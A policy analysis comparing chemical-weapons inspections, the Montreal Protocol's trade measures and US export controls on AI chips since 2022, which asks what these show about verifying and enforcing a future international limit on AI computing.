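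### Inspecting a plant without learning its secrets

The OPCW had carried out 4,891 inspections of industrial sites in more than 80 countries by August 2025, with a staff of about 100 inspectors. The inspectors compare a plant's equipment and records with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. A plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals gets 48 hours' notice, and an ordinary chemical plant gets five days' notice.

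Chemical companies worried that inspectors would pass their trade secrets to competitors. The inspectors are bound to secrecy, and a company can cover sensitive equipment or put away papers unrelated to the treaty. The instrument that analyses samples can also run in a "blinded" mode, which compares a sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and displays only the matches. Engineers hope to build something similar for AI chips, but this was easier for chemicals because a forbidden molecule has a known signature.

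The chemical industry nevertheless came to support the convention. Its representatives advised the negotiators and took part in trial inspections, and the treaty's trade rules gave companies a commercial reason to want their own countries to join. When the US Senate was considering ratification in 1997, the American chemical trade association warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. Only four countries remain outside the convention. Israel has signed without ratifying, and North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan have not signed.

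*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a strong analogy between chemical precursors, the ingredients of a weapon, and the chips needed for advanced AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would model an AI inspectorate partly on the OPCW, especially in its dealings with industry, but they see three difficulties. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge how dangerous a capability is. The inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work for chemicals, whereas AI changes substantially every six to 24 months. Inspectors would be hard to keep, because those at the OPCW and the IAEA earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

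### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine visits under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover only declared sites. If a party suspects a site anywhere else, it can demand a challenge inspection at short notice. The accused country has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection. The country must give inspectors access to establish the relevant facts, but it may protect sensitive information unrelated to the accusation.

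No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention in its early years but never requested an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to use such powers against a violator with a powerful patron. An accuser also risks revealing how it got its information, and if the inspectors find nothing, the suspect will appear innocent. The researchers suggest that anomalies in computing data should trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

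Syria was the obvious candidate for a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have asked for one in April 2018, when they bombed Syrian sites in response to a gas attack on the town of Douma. An inspection would have been lawful and might have produced evidence about the sites, but it could not have punished anyone, and the OPCW had already been inspecting Syria for more than four years.

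### Syria inside the convention

In August 2013 a chemical attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to US intelligence. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility. Syria joined the convention the following month because Russia and the United States pressed it to and because it wanted to avert American air strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. An international operation then removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tons of declared chemicals, and the OPCW confirmed in January 2016 that nothing on Syria's declaration was left.

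Syria's declaration was false. Assad's government had listed 26 locations, and the OPCW suspects there were about 100 more, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Inspectors held 27 rounds of consultations with Syrian officials, who amended the declaration 20 times. Of the 26 problems the inspectors had raised, 19 were still unresolved when Assad fell.

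Syria also went on using chemical weapons. An OPCW fact-finding mission looked into 76 allegations against various parties to the war and found 20 cases of likely or confirmed use: 14 involving chlorine, three sarin and three mustard gas. Chlorine is not on any schedule, so a treaty that banned only listed substances would have allowed the chlorine attacks.

The mission had no authority to name the attackers. A joint body of the OPCW and the UN did, and it blamed Syria for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. Russia then vetoed an extension of the joint body's mandate, which ended in November 2017. No member of the convention has a veto, and in June 2018 a majority gave the OPCW the power to identify attackers itself. Its investigators found reasonable grounds to hold the Syrian air force responsible for five more attacks, including the one on Douma, which killed 43 people they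 could name.

The members could impose few penalties. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote and to sit on the Executive Council, a sanction they had never used before. Asharq Al-Awsat reported 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions, with Russia, China and Iran among the opponents. Syria remained bound by all its duties under the convention. The suspension was to last until Syria had completed a list of required measures, according to OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), but Assad's government never completed them.

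Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. In June 2026 it added a production plant, two storage sites and hidden munitions to Syria's declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria was also holding 18 suspects, including senior officers. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus, on a proposal sponsored by 67 states, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*. In August the OPCW confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under its supervision since 2014. The work is unfinished, and in late November Syria was still asking for a timetable to end the special measures against it, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons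 legacy*.

Syria joined the convention under threat of force, and a change of government later led it to cooperate. Between those two events, inspections led to the removal of most of its large arsenal and established who had carried out several attacks, which may help to convict some of those responsible. There is no sign that losing a vote in The Hague changed Assad's behaviour. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, still counts the convention among the most successful disarmament treaties, though it notes allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan and Ukraine.

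### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls it notoriously violated. The worst offender was the Soviet Union, which helped draft the treaty and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to work on biological weapons.

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and plants and admit international visitors. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its officials said the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose its defences against biological attack and its companies' confidential information. The negotiators worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks. Other governments had objections, especially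 over export controls, but none had rejected the whole approach.

American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits. A microbe that a company has bred to make a drug can be its most valuable secret, and an inspector could carry it away on a swab. Visits would also have given less assurance than they do in the chemical industry, because a militarily useful stock of nerve agent takes tonnes of ingredients, whereas a small laboratory can grow bacteria from a single vial and destroy them before inspectors arrive. An AI laboratory's secrets are similarly easy to steal, because a trained model is a file that an intruder could copy. The data centre that trained the model is large and difficult to hide, like a chemical plant.

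Governments have returned to the subject slowly, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate. A working group on strengthening the convention started in 2023, and in 2026 it provisionally agreed on recommendations for helping countries that suffer a biological attack, according to GCSP's *Operationalizing Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention*.

### Phasing out the gases that destroy ozone

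Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and break down ozone, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, signed two years later, originally required industrialised countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As substitutes became available, the parties agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, then moved the deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 per cent by 2007 and end it by 2010.

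Once a chemical is on the Montreal Protocol's list, a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for everyone, and no country has to ratify the change. A limit on computing would need a similar procedure, because a fixed FLOP limit would soon be out of date, as the MTOPS limits were.

The parties also limited consumption, which they define as production plus imports minus exports. If they had limited only production, a country could have closed its factories and imported the same gases.

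In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer countries' extra costs of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. Donors had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Donors could still fail to pay, and Duval, writing in the Virginia Environmental Law Journal, asked whether a donor that did so was violating the Protocol and what developing countries could do about it.

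A committee of ten parties handles suspected breaches. Any party can report another, or itself if it expects to miss a deadline. The committee usually begins by agreeing on a timetable and arranging help, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend. It can also propose that the full meeting of parties suspend a country's treaty privileges, including its right to trade in the controlled chemicals. Russia tested this procedure in 1995, when it announced it would miss the 1996 deadline. The other parties moved to restrict its exports, while foreign donors offered money to close its plants. Russia ended CFC production in 2000, almost five years late.

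### Barrett's case for self-enforcing treaties

In the compliance debate, Chayes and Chayes ask how to help states keep their promises, and Downs and his colleagues ask how to punish those that don't. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, uses the Protocol to argue that both sides overlooked a state's ability to avoid punishment for non-compliance by withdrawing from a treaty or never joining. Since nobody can force a sovereign state to take part, a treaty has to be self-enforcing, which means that each country must be better off inside than outside and the other parties must want to carry out any threat they make.

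Barrett concludes that keeping countries in a treaty is harder than getting them to comply with it. A party would normally gain the most from cheating by behaving exactly as it would have outside the treaty. If the other parties can credibly threaten a penalty big enough to deter that, they can also deter every smaller violation.

The Protocol's main threat was a ban on trade with non-parties in CFCs and products containing them, such as refrigerators. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 30 units more than it gains from its own contribution to saving the ozone layer, and that it loses 1 unit for each party that refuses to trade with it. The country does better to stay out if there are ten parties but to join if there are more than 30, and each new party strengthens the incentive for the rest to join. The original problem resembled a prisoner's dilemma, but the trade ban created a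 tipping point beyond which every country wants to join the others.

Trade bans usually hurt the countries that impose them, which makes the threat less believable. In this case the parties also stood to gain from a ban, because without one, CFC production would have moved to countries outside the treaty, which economists call leakage. The parties would then have lost the business without saving the ozone layer. Barrett adds that the fund made the threat fair, since it would have been hard to justify punishing poor countries for refusing to pay for damage they had done little to cause.

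India shows how trade restrictions and payments worked together. It was planning to make and use more CFCs and at first refused to join the ozone treaty. It joined in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and it had been promised payments if it signed, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) notes that treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste also restrict trade with non-parties.

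Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which capped the greenhouse gas emissions of richer countries. A country that exceeded its cap by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the following period. But its next cap could be set only with its consent, so it could bargain for a looser one to cancel out the penalty, or refuse to take part. In 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 percentage points above its target.

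When Barrett wrote, the parties to the Montreal Protocol had never had to impose the trade ban. That could mean the threat worked, or that countries had other reasons to join. Barrett concedes that conditions were unusually favourable, because ozone loss harmed every country, chiefly through deaths from skin cancer, and replacing CFCs cost relatively little. India's case suggests that the trade ban and the payments did matter, at least for countries that expected to sell CFCs.

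### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont, an American company, made roughly a quarter of the world's CFCs and opposed controls on them for more than a decade. In September 1986 it announced its support for international limits. In March 1988, after a scientific panel had linked CFCs to falling ozone levels, it promised to stop making them.

According to Barrett, the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to develop and manufacture replacements, and the Protocol created a market for these by closing the market for CFCs. The replacements cost more, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs were legal. This explains why producers came to favour a full phase-out better than it explains DuPont's initial support for an international agreement. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s and had none ready to sell in 1986. It faced the prospect of stricter American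 rules and preferred an international agreement that would bind its foreign competitors too. CFCs also brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, so a wrong decision would have done it little financial harm.

### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam. Old foam and equipment still leaked it, but those emissions should have been slowly declining. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported in the journal Nature that the amount in the atmosphere was falling much more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions since 2012 had been about 13,000 tonnes a year (about 25 per cent) higher than in the previous decade, and concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

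A year later, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. They combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how the wind had carried the gas. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. It accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The researchers could not locate the rest because much of the world has no station close enough.

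The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces that admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected foam makers, closed illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. Global emissions fell from an average of about 69,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018 to about 52,000 in 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their pre-2013 level. The timing makes Chinese enforcement the most likely main cause, although part of the fall may have happened in places the stations do not cover.

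The case is encouraging about how a treaty can handle violations by private firms. China had comprehensive laws and a clean official record, yet illegal factories operated for years. Outsiders caught them without entering the country, and China then acted even though the other parties imposed no penalty. It had little reason to damage its standing in the treaty to protect a few makers of cheap foam. But about six years passed between the start of the increase in emissions and its publication, and a delay that long would matter far more in computing.

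### Conditions that computing lacks

Foreign instruments could not catch a secret training run by sampling the air, as they caught the CFC-11.

Computing also has no equivalent of the cheap substitutes for CFCs. After the phase-out, refrigerators still kept food cold, and most customers never noticed the change. No one sells a safe alternative that does everything a very large training run can do, so a strict cap would take away something valuable. CFCs were a sideline for DuPont, whereas AI is the main business of the leading developers and of Nvidia. Chip firms have already resisted American export controls, which are milder than a strict cap. Governments also have more at stake, because AI could give a country a military advantage over its rivals and CFCs did not.

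The Protocol's trade ban is the part that could transfer best. Countries that make AI chips could refuse to sell them to any state outside an agreement. They would have the same motive as the parties in Montreal, because otherwise developers would move their largest training runs to states that had stayed out. Few countries could now replace the chips they lost. But Barrett's tipping point depends on most of the market being inside the treaty, and if China stayed out and learned to make enough advanced chips, it could supply the other non-parties.

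## American controls on AI chips since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. This is the largest attempt yet to enforce a limit on computing power. China never agreed to the limit, so enforcement depends on the sellers, on the countries the chips pass through and on the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the rules, issues the licences and investigates violations.

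### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

A seller first checks the chip's total processing performance (TPP), which BIS calculates by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can perform per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives the rating of 15,832 listed in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The chip is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is the same. A chip rated at 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, and so do some slower chips with high performance for their area.

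The seller must also check who the buyer is. Since 2023, sending a chip to any foreign country has required a licence if the company receiving it, or that company's ultimate parent, is headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS confirmed in 2026 that this rule still applied, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The bureau also keeps an Entity List of organisations that need licences for goods other buyers can get without one, and it usually rejects their applications.

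TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most AI chips, so a rule on exports from the United States would not cover them. American law covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* describes as a control on certain foreign goods that are the direct product of controlled American technology or software. Advanced chip plants everywhere use American design software and equipment, so TSMC needs permission from BIS to supply a restricted chip to a Chinese customer. The rule does not require the consent of Taiwan's government, and it works because TSMC depends on American tools.

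Washington has less power over the machines that make chips, since the Dutch company ASML and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron produce several of the most important ones. Early in 2023 it persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict some of these machines under their own laws. That October BIS widened its list, apparently to match theirs, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The three governments signed no treaty, and each decides for itself what to license. ASML has told investors that China will provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

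### Chips designed to fit the limit

| Date | Change | Best Nvidia data-centre chip legally available to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits, on speed of calculation and of connections between chips | A800, later H800 |
| October 2023 | Limits on TPP and performance density | H20 |
| April 2025 | H20 needs a licence | None without a licence |
| August 2025 | H20 sales allowed for 15 per cent of the revenue | H20 |
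| January 2026 | H200 applications judged case by case | H200, with a licence |

The first rules covered chips that were both fast at arithmetic and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its best chips and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS dropped the connection speed test and added a test of performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area. This stopped makers from splitting the same computing power among several smaller chips to avoid the controls.

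Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP was only about 15 per cent of the H100's, but it could read its memory faster, which is very important for running a trained model. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, and in April 2025 BIS restricted the H20 as well. Nvidia got no grace period to sell its inventory and wrote off $4.5 billion, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025).

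Nvidia broke no rules by designing the A800, H800 and H20. Any limit based on a few technical measurements gives engineers a reason to improve whatever it leaves out. BIS stopped sales of the A800 and H800 in less than a year, but took more than a year to restrict the H20.

In January 2025, during its last days, the Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country except 18 allies. For most other countries, BIS would normally approve sales up to a national cap, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. A single buyer could import 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

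In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration said the rule would have burdened American firms and offended dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. It promised a replacement, which took 18 months. Asia Times describes the interval as a vacuum that Chinese firms quickly exploited.

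### Licences in return for payment

In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and President Trump lifted the ban. Nvidia's finance chief said the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). The deal had little effect because the Chinese government objected to the H20 on security grounds and Nvidia reportedly stopped making it.

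On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a far better chip than the US had previously allowed, with the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, and the government collected a 25 per cent import tariff when they entered. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government taxed the chips as imports.

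In January 2026, BIS set further conditions (Federal Register, 2026). A company could ship at most half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it shipped to customers for use in the United States. The buyer had to screen its own users, and an independent laboratory had to check every shipment before export. The volume limit was generous because it rose with American demand. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s for use in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China and Macau.

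Export licences are normally confidential, but in November 2026 a congressional committee published the figures. From December 2025 to May 2026 the government approved the sale of 879,000 chips to China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million companies had asked to ship, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Almost a third of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as linked to China's armed forces. Buying the chips did not in itself breach the licence terms, because the rule judged uses and users case by case.

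By May none of the chips had reached a buyer, and in July BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that very few had shipped, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the chips to China.

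### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still use one over the internet. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He also said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024 (ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*). Much of that capacity, though not all, was for Chinese customers.

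BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely reversed that position. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

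That threshold equals 758 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of top speed for 100 days, they would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly one-thirteenth of what 10,000 H100s would do. The rule limits the capacity a data centre provides rather than the size of a training run, so a customer with fewer chips could reach the same total by running them for longer. It adds together the capacity of data centres that share work, which makes it hard to assemble a large cluster from small rentals. A customer could still rent small, unconnected clusters in several places, but these are much less useful for training a large model.

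The supplier must also obtain the data centre's own checks on who owns the companies renting its chips. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. This shifts the work of gathering evidence from BIS to firms and discourages data centres from withholding information.

A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence even if it bought its chips years ago, and existing providers had 90 days to get one. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, if the supplier reports them. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent chips there.

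The rule also requires a licence for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS sees a high risk of diversion, although American-owned buyers are exempt if the supplier reports each month. Foreign manufacturers now need permission more often before they make advanced chips designed by Chinese companies. The government may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

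The rule immediately led the Chinese developer Moonshot AI to cancel a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips, and Samsung and TSMC reportedly paused some shipments to Chinese customers (Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*). The rule may not survive a court challenge intact. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm WilmerHale, points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the bill to regulate such access. That bill has not become law.

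### How many chips are smuggled

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Grunewald and Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, relied on press investigations and other indirect evidence. It estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to show whether the controls had minor gaps or were failing badly. The Financial Times, working from sales contracts, company filings and interviews, reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025.

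Court cases provide firmer evidence about methods, though they cover only the people who were caught. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They had allegedly bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a company that had never dealt in property despite its name. A larger case in Texas involved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, which the smugglers relabelled with an invented brand name. A businessman and his company pleaded guilty. Prosecutors announced the case on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump agreed to let China buy the H200.

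The largest case began in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. They alleged that a company in South-East Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers as a front for Chinese customers, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in 2025. According to the indictment, the conspirators filled a warehouse with dummy servers to deceive inspectors. If that is true, inspectors could not have detected the diversion by counting servers, and would have had to test the machines or check their serial numbers.

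Prices suggest that smuggling has not met demand. By the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier, one source told Reuters. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Beijing's limits on imports also raised these prices, so the prices do not reflect the effect of the American controls alone.

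US licensing decisions could have mattered more than smuggling. The government approved the export of 879,000 chips in six months, more than six times the median CNAS estimate of the number smuggled in all of 2024.

### A small agency and a large trade

BIS has fewer than 600 employees and a 2026 budget of about $235 million, an amount Nvidia takes in as revenue in less than five hours. The bureau also licenses many other goods, from machine tools to gun silencers, and in 2025 one officer was responsible for checking exports across South-East Asia and Australasia. In August 2025 the offices that handle China had vacancies, and officials called the licence backlog the worst in more than 30 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*.

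The bureau has imposed some large fines. In February 2026 the American equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending $126 million worth of machines to a Chinese company on the Entity List. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, this was the legal maximum of twice the value of the goods. In 2025 the design software company Cadence agreed to pay BIS $95 million, plus forfeitures, after employees of its Chinese subsidiary supplied a military university under an alias.

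If the maximum fine is twice the value of an illegal sale, the expected fine exceeds the profit only when the chance of receiving that fine is more than half the seller's profit margin. A company as profitable as Nvidia, which kept 56 per cent of its revenue as profit in the latest quarter, would need to face more than a 28 per cent chance. Prison, lost customers and a ban on exporting add to the deterrent, but delays in punishment weaken it. Applied Materials made its illegal shipments in 2021 and 2022, and Cadence's began in 2015.

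The United States imposes no penalty on the Chinese government, and Chinese buyers risk little more than being added to the Entity List. The controls deter people who want to keep doing business with the United States, but do little to deter a shell company set up for a single deal.

### The order to Anthropic

The US government has far more power over companies at home. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force the American developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and let them return on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues the result was a licensing system in practice.

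Stopping access to these models was much easier than recovering smuggled chips, because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and could switch them off, whereas a chip keeps working for whoever has it. The episode is therefore good evidence that the US government could make its own developers obey a treaty limit, but not that a foreign government could verify their compliance. BIS did not announce the order in its news releases, and officials who can impose such a restriction at their discretion can also lift it at their discretion.

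### What Nvidia, Washington and Beijing want

Chip companies have opposed most of the controls. The SIA (2024), the industry's trade association, reports that China bought 35 per cent of the chips American firms sold in 2022, and argues that this revenue pays for the research that keeps the United States ahead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in 2025 that China's AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026.

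Nvidia now depends much less on direct sales to China. Licensed chips sold there brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about 2 per cent of its $115.8 billion revenue (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). Sales to overseas data centres with Chinese customers may matter more. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects no overall loss because other customers are waiting for its chips. If it is right, a strict limit on sales to one country would cost it little while demand elsewhere exceeds supply, but a worldwide limit on computing would cost it a great deal.

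The United States has used the controls to bargain as well as to protect its security. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least half-owned by listed ones, closing a loophole for shell companies. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, it suspended the change for a year (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). In July 2026 the United Arab Emirates gained licence-free access to advanced chips for its government and certain companies. BIS cited the country's military support and its promises to invest in American data centres.

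China also had leverage in those trade talks. It processes most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them. In October it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, a rule that closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. China suspended the October rules for a year in the same truce that suspended the American ownership rule, with each government giving up some enforcement to get a product it could not quickly replace.

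Beijing also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. According to CNA, officials told firms in July that they could receive limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese processors for running models. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the remote-access rule, which it said abused export controls and departed from what the two presidents had agreed (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

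### Three bills in Congress

Many members of Congress want controls that a president cannot trade away. Eastland reports that on 3 December 2026 the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it has not yet voted on the final version of this one.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.
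- The Match Act would have officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then apply American controls to foreign suppliers. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to carry a way of tracking their location or monitoring inventories.

Nvidia helped defeat an earlier bill, in 2025, that would have given American customers first claim on its chips. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Huang at a hearing on 3 December that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against it.

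The Match Act would change the terms of cooperation with allies. The Dutch and Japanese governments adopted their controls under American pressure but kept the power to decide what to license. If the United States overrode those decisions, its controls would cover more machines in the short run but also give ASML and Tokyo Electron a reason to remove American parts from their products. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an article by a former congressman, notes that after Congress tightened controls on satellites in 1998, foreign manufacturers began advertising models without American components.

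### Delay or self-sufficiency

The controls have made advanced computing scarce in China. Chinese companies applied for almost four times as many chips as Washington approved, and they pay very high prices on the unofficial market. CNA reports that Chinese chips still cannot match the H200 in every respect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips. This is the most direct evidence of delay, although Moonshot has reason to describe the controls as harmful.

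Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent and that the restrictions had given local companies energy and government support (Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*). A ban on a company's best products would reduce its market share whether or not its competitors improved, so the figure proves less than Huang suggested. Huawei's growth is better evidence. According to Townhall, it shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. These figures don't measure how powerful the chips are, but they show that Huawei has found a large market that Nvidia used to dominate.

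China was trying to build its own chip industry well before 2022, but the controls on chips guaranteed customers for Chinese chips that would otherwise have struggled against Nvidia's. These controls increase demand for Huawei's products, while the controls on chipmaking machines limit how many Huawei can make and how good they are.

Sales of the H200 tested whether Washington could reverse this. American officials hoped that a good but not leading chip would weaken demand for Chinese ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Beijing then held hundreds of thousands of H200s at the border, although Chinese companies were short of computing power, and the looser controls did not restore China's dependence on American chips. Beijing may have decided on self-sufficiency regardless of what the United States offered. It could also reasonably doubt that supplies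 would last, because within nine months Washington had banned the H20, allowed it for a fee and then replaced it with a better chip.

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI developers, but also sped up the growth of a rival supply chain. To a government that expects the decisive period in AI to be short, the delay may matter more than the rival supply chain. But an agreement on computing would have to last beyond that period, and the United States and its allies cannot withhold advanced chips that China makes for itself.

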